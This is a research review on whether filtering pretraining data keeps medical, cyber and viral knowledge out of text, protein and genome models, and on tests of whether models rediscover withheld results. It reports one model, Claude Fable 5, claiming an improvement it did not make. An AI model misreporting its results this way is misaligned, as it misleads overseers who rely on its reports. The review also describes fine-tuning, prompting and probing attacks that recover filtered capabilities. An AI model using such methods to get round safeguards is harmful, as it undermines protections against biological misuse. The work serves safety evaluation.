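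The advantage of token filtering also seems to depend on how much the document filter deletes. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed almost nine times as much medical text to undo the token filter as to undo the document filter. *DETER* repeated the comparison with a document filter that removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, and found that for models of about one billion parameters, undoing the token filter took only 2.2 times as much text as undoing the document filter. A document filter that deletes that much of the corpus probably removes many documents that are only partly medical, along with the medical fragments they contain.

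In another experiment, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier, which let more medical tokens into the training data. Even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. If most of the models' remaining medical ability had come from reasoning about harmless text, a few more medical tokens should have made little difference. At this scale, the models' remaining medical knowledge seems to have come mainly from medical text that got past the filter.

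The token-filtered models are also a modest test of compositional leakage. They kept nearly all of their knowledge of biology, the best starting point for inferring medicine, but still scored near chance on medical exams. However, much of medicine, such as drug names and usual doses, does not follow from biology.

The filtered models had little medical knowledge but could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier reading their internal activations could tell it from other text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. The classifier had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

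### Whether larger models fill in the gaps

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, even though larger models are better at drawing inferences. The compute slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the trend to larger models. They mainly studied a method that trains a separate, removable part of the network for each sensitive subject, and they used filtered models as the standard to match. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Most of the corpus was web text and code, with a small share of general scientific papers. Four subjects made up about a quarter of a percent each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that is rare in such data. In the scaling experiment,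 the filtered models' training data included virology but not the other three subjects, so the trend applies only to those three.

The team expressed each result as a compute ratio. If a filtered model predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the unfiltered model did 60 percent of the way through its training, the ratio is 0.6. A perfect filter would bring the ratio to 0 for the removed subjects and leave it at 1 for everything else. The ratio for the removed subjects was lower for larger models, while the ratios for virology and general text stayed about the same across model sizes.

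Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves at predicting cybersecurity papers mostly because it is learning English and the basic habits of written argument, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned these, so more of its improvement has to come from learning about cybersecurity itself, which filtering removes from the training data. A smaller experiment with children's stories shows how much general language can contribute. Models that had read no stories on a given topic, such as meetings with aliens, had an average ratio of 0.78 on the topics they had missed. When given the opening of an alien story in which a boy hears a whirring noise before dawn, a model trained with alien stories continued with a spaceship, while a model trained without them continued with a small robot.

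This counts against the idea that larger models infer what is missing. If they were getting better at working out cybersecurity from the remaining text, the filtered models would have kept pace with the unfiltered ones, and the ratio would have held steady or risen. To measure knowledge of the subject rather than the format, the team left general scientific papers in the training data, so that every model had seen how papers are laid out and cited.

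The same paper tested the effect of missed documents on models of 400 million parameters. The team hid half of the labels and had the filter treat every unlabelled document as harmless, which is close to a recall of 50 percent. The filtered model's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, so removing half of the documents set it back by only 15 percent of its training, presumably because the other half repeated much of the same material. The method with removable parts lowered the ratio further, to 0.60. The researchers think that once a part has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject. That would help with hazardous documents that a filter misses, but there is less reason to expect it to help with knowledge that a model infers from general science.

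*DETER* reports less encouraging results on scale. It compared filtered and unfiltered models at four sizes by how well they predicted the correct answers to medical exam questions. The gap in loss between document-filtered and unfiltered models was 1.39 at 113 million parameters and 1.27 at about a billion, with no clear trend in between. On this measure, the filter became neither more nor less effective as models grew.

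The results are compatible because the studies used different units. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before, so a constant gap in loss corresponds to a growing factor in computation. This conversion may explain part of the growth in the compute slowdown. But if larger models were inferring the missing medical knowledge, the gap in loss would shrink instead of staying constant.

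In *DETER*, larger document-filtered models needed slightly less medical text to relearn enough to match unfiltered ones. The amount fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens as the models grew, although the larger models had read about nine times as much in pretraining. Roland and colleagues gave their filtered models about half a million tokens on each removed subject, but the larger models recovered little. One likely reason for the difference is that the models in *DETER* were also learning the style of medical papers, which is quick to learn. O'Brien's models resisted relearning through 305 million tokens of training, but this result is even harder to compare because that team scored answers to questions instead of predictions of text.

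If larger models do need less text to relearn a subject, each hazardous document that a filter misses could have a greater effect on them. Rathi and Radford warn that the scaling trend could reverse for this reason. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a handful in its prompt.

### What the scaling trend leaves open

The trend compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, but the danger depends on what the filtered model can do. Suppose a small unfiltered model scores 40 percent on a four-option test and its filtered counterpart scores 35 percent, while a much larger pair scores 80 and 45 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the share of the above-chance score that survives filtering falls from two thirds to a little over a third. The filter looks more effective at the larger size, even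 though the filtered model's score has risen by ten points. If 45 percent were enough to help somebody do harm, only the larger filtered model would be dangerous. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept improving at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

Loss is also an insensitive measure of inference because it averages over every token. If a model works out a crucial step that appears once in every thousand tokens, and its loss on that token drops by 5, the average loss drops by only 0.005, which is easy to miss. Roland and colleagues accept that loss may not be a complete measure. They also ran each experiment only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models.

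The more serious limit is the kind of model tested. Apart from Anthropic's models, whose size is undisclosed, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien's models had no separate training in following instructions. Those in the scaling experiment had no training after pretraining, and Rathi and Radford gave their largest models only brief training in answering questions and chatting. None of these three teams used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length. In the experiments with planted facts, models of this sort mostly failed to combine two separate facts internally. Larger models, and models allowed to write out the steps, were more successful. Tests on models that cannot yet make such inferences will not show whether better models could use them to get around a filter.

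Even if models had made such inferences, the tests would have made them hard to see. Most measured how well a model predicted a text or picked an answer immediately, so they would miss a model that could reach the answer only after several pages of reasoning. The trend is therefore good evidence that larger models do not passively absorb a removed subject from the text around it, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could deliberately reconstruct it. The trend also comes entirely from models of text, so separate evidence is needed for models trained on protein or genome sequences.

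### Facts and behaviour

Filtering has been less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping out factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe two other projects that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful replies than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team ran its own attacks on a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of these projects. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks, and made it more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies.

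Their tentative explanation is that a filter can keep out precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the corpus, but not a general tendency. Rathi and Radford make a related point about toxicity. A model trained without toxic documents has still seen the words they use in other contexts, and it can form insults from those words without knowing any rare facts. This is close to compositional leakage, except that the model rebuilds a behaviour rather than knowledge.

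A hazardous project would need some rare facts, as well as general skill at planning, interpreting results and troubleshooting. These experiments suggest that a filter can keep many of the rare facts out of a small model, but a model can learn the general skills from accounts of almost any practical work. A filtered model could therefore fail every question about those facts and still be good at working out why something went wrong.

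## Protein and genome models trained without viral data

In the text experiments, any hazardous knowledge a model still had after its training data was filtered could have come from hazardous passages the filter missed. Models trained on biological sequences largely avoid this problem because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can use these labels to exclude viruses, without needing a classifier to judge the content.

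### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Genome models train similarly on DNA, which has four letters, but usually predict each letter from those before it.

The strings contain no description of what any protein does. But evolution tends to remove changes that stop a protein from working, so if nearly all related proteins have the same amino acid at some position, that position probably matters. A model that has learned these patterns can estimate the effect of a mutation. Suppose it gives the usual amino acid at one position a probability of 40 percent and a substitute 2 percent. The mutation's score is then the natural logarithm of 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or about −3, which suggests that the substitution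 would harm the protein.

To test such scores, researchers use them to rank many mutations and compare that order with the order from laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doctors can use these predictions to interpret mutations in a patient's genes. The same kind of prediction could help someone alter a virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data.

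### Filtering by ancestry

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effects of this kind of filter in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained ESM-2, a widely used type of protein model, from scratch at five sizes between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The full corpus held about 49.5 million proteins, and the team made four filtered versions of it.

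| Exclusion tier | What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The tiers are nested, so each one removes everything in the rows below it. (Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, unlike bacteria.) Tier 1 is close to a document filter with perfect recall and precision. Tier 0 also removes the harmless material most similar to the target, which here means non-viral proteins that are close relatives of viral ones. The team counted a protein as a close relative if it matched a viral one at 30 percent or more of its positions, over most of its length. There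 were more than four such relatives for every viral protein.

Some viral proteins may be mislabelled as belonging to other organisms, but tier 0 would often remove them anyway because they resemble correctly labelled ones. Missed documents are therefore unlikely to explain much of what the filtered models could still do.

The researchers gave the models three tests: predicting hidden amino acids, ranking mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. They removed near-copies of the test proteins from the training data. At 3 billion parameters, the tier 1 filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173, so the probability the model typically gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 16 percent. Precision at predicting these contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points. On non-viral proteins, the loss barely changed and contact prediction improved slightly.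 As in the text models, the filter had a greater effect on larger models.

### How much the filtered models gained from scale

On the mutation test, the unfiltered model's average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest. The tier 1 model's rose by 0.071. Dividing one gain by the other gives a measure of transfer from the data that remained:

transfer = filtered model's gain from scaling ÷ unfiltered model's gain from scaling

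The result is 36 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 60), compared with 99 percent for non-viral proteins (96 to 103). The filtered model had no labelled viral proteins to learn from, so nearly all of its 0.071 must have come from other organisms. The result is therefore a rare, though rough, estimate of something close to compositional leakage. It is based on 31 sets of viral measurements, and the team trained each model only once, so the interval does not include variation between training runs.

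The surviving share compares the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model at one size, while transfer compares their gains over the smallest models. If both small models had scored 0.10, the measured gains would put the large unfiltered model at 0.296 and the large filtered one at 0.171, a surviving share of 58 percent. If both had started at 0.30, the surviving share would be 75 percent. Transfer would be 36 percent in either case because it leaves out whatever the smallest models could already do. At the smallest size, the filter made almost no difference to the mutation scores.

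A surviving share can also be calculated from the paper's figures. On 18 sets of viral measurements, the largest tier 0 model had an average correlation of 0.141, compared with 0.257 for the unfiltered model. Random guessing would give a correlation of zero, so the surviving share is 0.141 ÷ 0.257, or 55 percent. Much of this may not be knowledge of viruses, because a model can score above zero using rules that hold for any protein. One such rule is that swapping an amino acid for a chemically similar one usually does little harm.

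Neither ratio measures whether the remaining ability is dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk. The filtered model's own score also kept rising with model size, as in the text experiments.

### One family of viruses accounts for most of the loss

Filtering affected some viruses much more than others, which the averages do not show. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, one family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the tier 1 filter's total effect on the largest model's loss, and the next accounted for less than 7 percent.

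The same family had the largest fall in the mutation test, where its average correlation dropped by 0.342 across six sets of measurements. Two other families, with 14 sets between them, dropped by less than 0.02 each. A fourth family's correlation fell by 0.294, but it had only three sets, so the true change could have been zero. The average fall across all 31 sets was 0.124, or about 0.07 without the worst-affected family.

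A family's score can hold steady after filtering because harmless data supplied the missing knowledge, or because the unfiltered model predicted the family poorly to begin with. The unfiltered models predicted one family far better than the rest, and that family's score fell the most. The better the largest unfiltered model predicted a family, the more filtering tended to lower its score. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so for many families its scores had little room to fall.

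A surviving share near 100 percent can therefore mean either that all the knowledge survived filtering or that the unfiltered model had none to begin with. The unfiltered model's score usually distinguishes the two, but an average over all families can hide the difference.

### Which knowledge came from harmless proteins

In the two largest model sizes, filtering reduced the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements more for viral fitness than for viral stability. Stability is how well a mutated protein keeps its folded shape, and fitness is how well the protein or the virus carrying it functions.

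A plausible reason is that all proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn much about stability from bacterial or mouse proteins. A viral protein's function inside a host cell is more specific to the virus. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because only six of the viral datasets measured stability. Those six also covered different proteins from the fitness datasets, so some of the difference may come from the choice of proteins.

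Training on some viruses evidently did little to make up for missing data on others. Tier 3 removed only 13 percent of the viral proteins and left only proteins from viruses that do not infect humans, but at 650 million parameters it caused 82 percent as much loss as removing all viral proteins. Performance on the families that stayed in the corpus was mostly unaffected. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that controlling access to data on a few dangerous families could limit what models learn about them.

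Close non-viral relatives helped more. The table shows how much higher the loss on viral proteins was in tiers 0 and 1 than in the unfiltered model. The last column gives the part of the tier 0 increase that disappeared when the relatives stayed in the corpus.

| Model size | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Part made up by relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.086 | 0.074 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.161 | 0.125 | 22% |
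| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.173 | 33% |

The filter became more effective as model size increased, but the harmless relatives also became more useful to the model. This is possible because the unfiltered model improved fastest. Given the rising percentages, the scaling trend does not show that larger models make less use of neighbouring data. The percentages come from only three model sizes with one training run each, which is not enough for a forecast.

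It is debatable whether this counts as inference from harmless material. A relative that matches a viral protein at a third of its positions is partly a different protein and partly a loose version of the same one. In a text corpus, some of these relatives would be more like fragments of the filtered documents than like unrelated documents such as cookbooks.

In another experiment, the team took the largest tier 0 model after pretraining and trained it further, using only laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on the 18 viral sets rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On 16 other viral sets, chosen to be unlike the viral measurements in the main benchmark, the same training closed 33 percent of the gap.

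The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The measurements may have helped both models use what they had already learned about proteins, which would be a form of elicitation. Either way, a developer who tested the filtered model only at the end of pretraining would have underestimated it, and no filter aimed at viruses would have removed the data that improved it.

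Restoring the rest requires the withheld sequences, most of which are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovering the lost performance in the largest model would cost less than about $80 in computing, not counting the work of finding and preparing the data. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it is too low to provide more than very little support for a claim that the model will remain incapable after release.

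### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers have used the same safeguard in released models. Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, built by the Arc Institute, Stanford, NVIDIA and others. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data and kept those that infect bacteria, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model predicted the excluded viruses' DNA poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with measured fitness. When the team prompted it with part of a human viral protein, its completions were about as accurate as random ones. They concluded that the exclusion had worked as intended.

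Missed viral sequences are harder to rule out here than in the ESM-2 experiments. Evo 2's corpus included 854 billion letters of DNA from environmental and gut samples, which mix DNA from many organisms. It also included thousands of animal and plant genomes, which carry the remains of ancient viral infections. These remains make up about 8 percent of human DNA. No tier 0 filter removed this material. The poor scores suggest that the model learned little from it, or at least little that shows in its predictions.

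The larger difficulty is that nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses left in. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, says that removing the sequences weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses. This is likely, but the developers showed only that the model did worse on these viruses than on other organisms. That doesn't establish that the removal was the cause, because in the ESM-2 results some viral families were hard to predict even for models that had trained on them.

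*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of options in each prediction. Guessing evenly among the four DNA letters would give 4. On 12 human-infecting viruses, the 7-billion-parameter version had a median perplexity of 3.83, little better than guessing. The team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have worsened its performance. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, it is impossible to tell how much the filtering raised the perplexity.

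The same study also tested whether training on viruses that infect bacteria helps a model with viruses that infect humans. The team trained one copy of Evo 2 further on bacterial viruses and another on human-infecting viruses, then tested both on a virus that was in neither training set. The task was to identify mutations with a particular effect, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model and the copy trained on bacterial viruses did no better than chance. The copy trained on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, against 0.8 for a specialised tool. Training on bacterial viruses apparently didn't help, but any benefit would be hard to detect on a test where even training on human-infecting viruses raised the score only to 0.59.

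### Signals in Evo 2's hidden layers

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They suspected that Evo 2 might contain information about viruses that did not appear in its output, so they used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations using some labelled examples. The model's own scores for viral mutations had an average correlation of only 0.034 with the measurements. A probe reached about 0.16, similar to a version of ESM-2 trained on viral proteins. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

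That goes further than the evidence. The researchers fitted the probe to 5,600 labelled viral mutations and tested it on others from the same sets of measurements, so it could learn about viruses from the labels. As a good control for this, they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8 percent higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. The Llama probe therefore achieved nearly two thirds of Evo 2's correlation without any DNA training in the underlying model.

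The remainder suggests that Evo 2's general knowledge of DNA gave the probe useful information, as the non-viral measurements did for ESM-2. But it does not show that the filter failed to remove what viral training would have added. The ESM-2 comparison cannot settle that either, because ESM-2 is a different kind of model, is weak on viruses, and Wei and colleagues scored it without giving it any labelled examples. The missing test is to run the same probe on an unfiltered Evo 2.

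Wei and colleagues also tested how much restoring some of the excluded data improves predictions for other viruses. Further training on a virus's close relatives improved predictions for a species the team had held back. When the viruses belonged to different genera, predictions improved partially in one case and not at all in another. A filter that removed a few named species but left their close relatives would therefore achieve little. The team describe the model's abilities as limited and not readily usable for harm.

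According to Black and colleagues, the developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, removed viral sequences and sequences on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins from its training data. The developers also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues report that the data filter substantially reduced the model's accuracy on viral mutations and did little harm elsewhere. They note that nobody had tested how well such filters resist tampering as biological models grow, which was one reason for their study.

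### What carries over to text

The protein results support the finding from text that larger models do not automatically learn a removed subject from the related data that remains. Because protein data is so different from text, this pattern is less likely to be a quirk of web pages or of one team's classifier.

The division between general and particular knowledge probably applies to the protein models too. They seem to have learned more from other organisms about viral stability than about viral fitness, which fits the earlier contrast between knowing why bakers brown butter and knowing one bakery's oven temperature.

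The 36 percent figure does not apply to text. It describes one type of model, one task and one way of drawing the boundary, and a text corpus has no equivalent of the tree of life, so a developer cannot draw the boundary as cleanly. Proteins also resemble one another because of shared descent, whereas a harmless document may supply a missing step without resembling the hazardous one at all. Removing near neighbours, as tier 0 does, would leave that document in the corpus.

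Text also contains explanations. A reader who learns from a chemistry book why a reaction works and when it fails can apply those reasons to cases the book doesn't cover. A protein corpus contains only sequences, and models like ESM-2 score them without writing out any reasoning. Poor transfer to viral proteins in a protein model is therefore weak evidence that a large text model, given time to reason, would also fail to reconstruct the filtered knowledge.

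## Tests of whether models rediscover results they never saw

Unlike a protein model, a language model can work on a problem for hours. Researchers test what it can derive in that time by withholding a known result and asking the model for it. Some make a trained model unlearn the result. Others train a model only on text from before the discovery, or choose a discovery made after the model's training data was collected. The outcome means little if the model succeeds with traces of the result still in it, or if it fails but would have failed even when given the result.

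### Unlearning an algorithm and asking for it back

Yang called the unlearning version "unlearning as ablation", because an ablation experiment removes part of a system to see what that part contributed. The researcher removes a result and its forget-closure, the supporting material that leads to it, then looks for traces by rewording questions, examining the model's internal activations and checking whether a little fine-tuning brings the result back. If none turn up, the model has to derive the result from a set of permitted axioms and tools, in a form that a computer can check, such as a formal proof or a program that passes hidden tests. The researcher also tests unrelated abilities to see whether the unlearning damaged the model in general.

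Yang outlined two pilot studies, one with a theorem and one with an algorithm for searching text, and suggested later versions for physics, chemistry and biology. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) carried out the algorithm part with 20 standard computer science algorithms. The theorem study and the versions for the sciences are still proposals.

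Training a new model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so the team made copies of three open-weight models and had each copy unlearn one algorithm. They first trained the copy to decline questions about the algorithm, then rewarded it for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They did not try to remove the whole forget-closure.

In the recovery test, the model had to solve a programming problem within a time limit that required an efficient method. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, it had to invent a program whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. The model could run code, and after each failed submission a second copy of it commented on what went wrong. For each algorithm, the team ran 128 trials without hints, 128 with a general hint, and 128 with a step-by-step explanation.

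| Model | Success without hints | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints | Algorithms recovered without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

The last two models reason at length before answering, and before unlearning they could solve almost all of the problems. The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one that reasons at length recovered algorithms more than four times as often. (It was also the better programmer to begin with.)

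Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Difficulty explains most of the pattern. Of the 12 algorithms rated easier by a programming site, 11 were each recovered by at least one model, while none of the six rated harder were recovered. The exception was Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list using a single counter. The program is only a few lines long, but it depends on an unexpected idea, which can make even a short answer hard to reach. Even with a general hint, no model succeeded more than 6 percent of the time.

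Some of the successes probably came from memory. When Zhao and colleagues questioned the unlearned models about Dijkstra's algorithm, two of the three still revealed something about it in more than a quarter of their answers. Those two then recovered it in 56 and 88 percent of trials. Unlearning may also have caused some of the failures by damaging the models. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 percent after unlearning, and to 46 percent in the copy that had lost one of the nine unrecovered algorithms. Leftover memory raises the recovery rate but damage lowers it, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models can derive.

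In another experiment, the team left the weights unchanged and only blocked the models from writing an algorithm's name. This lowered the recovery rate by an average of 23 percentage points across four models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters. So a model can fail to produce knowledge it still has because it lacks the right cue. When a filtered model fails, its developer should check whether a user could change the result by supplying the right word.

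Comments on failed attempts raised the models' success rates but did not help them recover more algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded 20.5 percent of the time without comments, 30.1 percent with comments from a copy of itself and 36.6 percent with comments from a stronger model. It recovered ten algorithms in each case.

Even so, a score of zero does not prove that recovery is impossible. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 28 percent of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand, which is a practical number for anyone with a program that checks the answers.

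### Models trained only on old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Several teams have built models this year using only data from before a cutoff date. These models are still far from such a breakthrough, according to a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

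Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described physical observations to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model failed most of the time, and usually imitated the wording of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

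A good answer from a model meant to learn only from pre-1900 text could still come from later text that leaked into its training data. The project's standard base model includes some data from after 1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developers trained this separate 3.3-billion-parameter version to avoid that data.

Leaks also affected talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Levine and colleagues used a document-level filter to remove later text, but an earlier, smaller version still knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the full version also knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They think this knowledge probably came from modern documents with the wrong date (missed documents)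 and from later introductions or footnotes in old books (fragments). They also found that modern transcription software can insert modern facts when it reads scanned pages. Claude models then helped with post-training, which was another way for the model to pick up modern habits.

These leaks are easy to recognise because nobody could have deduced the division of Germany from text written before 1931. But if talkie described a working helicopter, which Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, a researcher could not easily tell whether the model had worked out the design or read about it. Levine and colleagues propose inventions of this kind as tests but report no results for them.

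Questions about historical events can help detect leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and counts correct answers about events after the training cut-off as evidence of leakage. The paper adds that a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a later account of it. This method can indicate that a corpus has leaks, but the amount may differ by subject, since a corpus could leak a lot of political history and very little physics, or the reverse.

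It is also hard to confirm from a model's behaviour where its knowledge stops. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840 by measuring its surprise at each year's events. The surprise rises gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of the later training text end in 1820, and officials did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. A date limit removes some knowledge of the years before it, because people often write about events long afterwards. Models of older text with no cut-off at 1840 also showed a rise, so a rise alone does not identify the cut-off.

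*SciTBERT* (2026) dates its training text the most carefully. It presents a separate model of scientific and technical text for each year from 2013 to 2025, and dates each document by the latest time at which someone could have produced the text. It also rebuilds the tokenizer, the list of word pieces a model uses, for each year, because a list made from later papers could contain later terms. But these models fill in hidden words and do not write, so they cannot attempt a derivation.

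Talkie's clearest test of derivation used computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues put a few example programs in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models like Talkie did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains code, but they improved slowly as they got larger.

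Missing knowledge was only one of talkie's handicaps. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Date-limited models are also small by current standards. A date limit also removes far more than a filter for hazardous documents, because it excludes all later science, including the harmless textbooks that a filtered model would keep.

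Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a deeper reason to expect models to fail to rediscover relativity. Einstein had very little data that pointed to the new theory, so Zahavy argues that statistical learning could not have produced its premises, and nobody can deduce premises from nothing. A language model could plausibly work out the consequences of premises it is given, but Zahavy concludes that current models are structurally unable to produce the premises themselves. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, which Zhang Jiaxin also describes, fits this view. They trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different wrong law for each planetary system.

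Failures by small models do not establish a structural limit. Relativity is also a harder test than most filtered knowledge would be, because it requires inventing new premises. A model that has read modern chemistry textbooks already has the premises of chemistry and needs to apply them to a case that the filter removed.

### A training method newer than the models

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether stronger models could rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method they could not have read about. In SDPO, a language model trains by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used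 for training, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 points and SDPO 60, Sol would have scored 51.5. A more generous estimate is 35 percent, but Sol's method slowed training, and the 15 percent figure compares the methods after similar running times. That figure also excludes gains from rerunning almost identical experiments until one happened to score well, which both Sol and Fable 5 did. Sol's improvement seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one, although Fable 5 reported that it had.

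Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It also searched the code it had been given for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO too but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

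If models that know the method cannot match the original result, Sol's 15 percent must partly reflect poor execution. The fairest comparison is therefore between one model's scores with and without the paper. Poor execution cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Owen and Bye looked at the methods themselves and found no useful new idea in either.

The test covers only one discovery, and such tests go out of date within months. Checks for whether a model has memorised a paper can also be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that the post listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that appeared two months after the model's release.

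A person trying to get around a filter also has an advantage over a researcher looking for something new, because they usually know that the missing method exists. In a test by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents must reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. They start from a method that takes 3,290 steps and know that a better one exists. The latest record claim is 2,600 steps. The Livermore physicists had a similar advantage, since they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

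### What AI has derived in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond its training text. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, a single agent would have needed about a century. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

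The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had something like one of Zhao and colleagues' general hints, but they still had to derive a proof that nobody had published.

OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, are another example. The standard fast method takes about n log n operations for n measurements. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that OpenAI proved in November that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method can use fewer. For a million measurements, leaving out constant factors, this cuts the operations per measurement from about 20 to between four and five. A computer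 has checked this proof too.

No document in the training data could have contained these answers, so they are stronger evidence of derivation than any test with a deleted fact. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the problems AI failed to solve get much less attention. Producing them also took far more computation than the other tests. These results mean that a developer who filters training data cannot assume a conclusion is out of reach just because it follows from the remaining text only by a long chain of reasoning.

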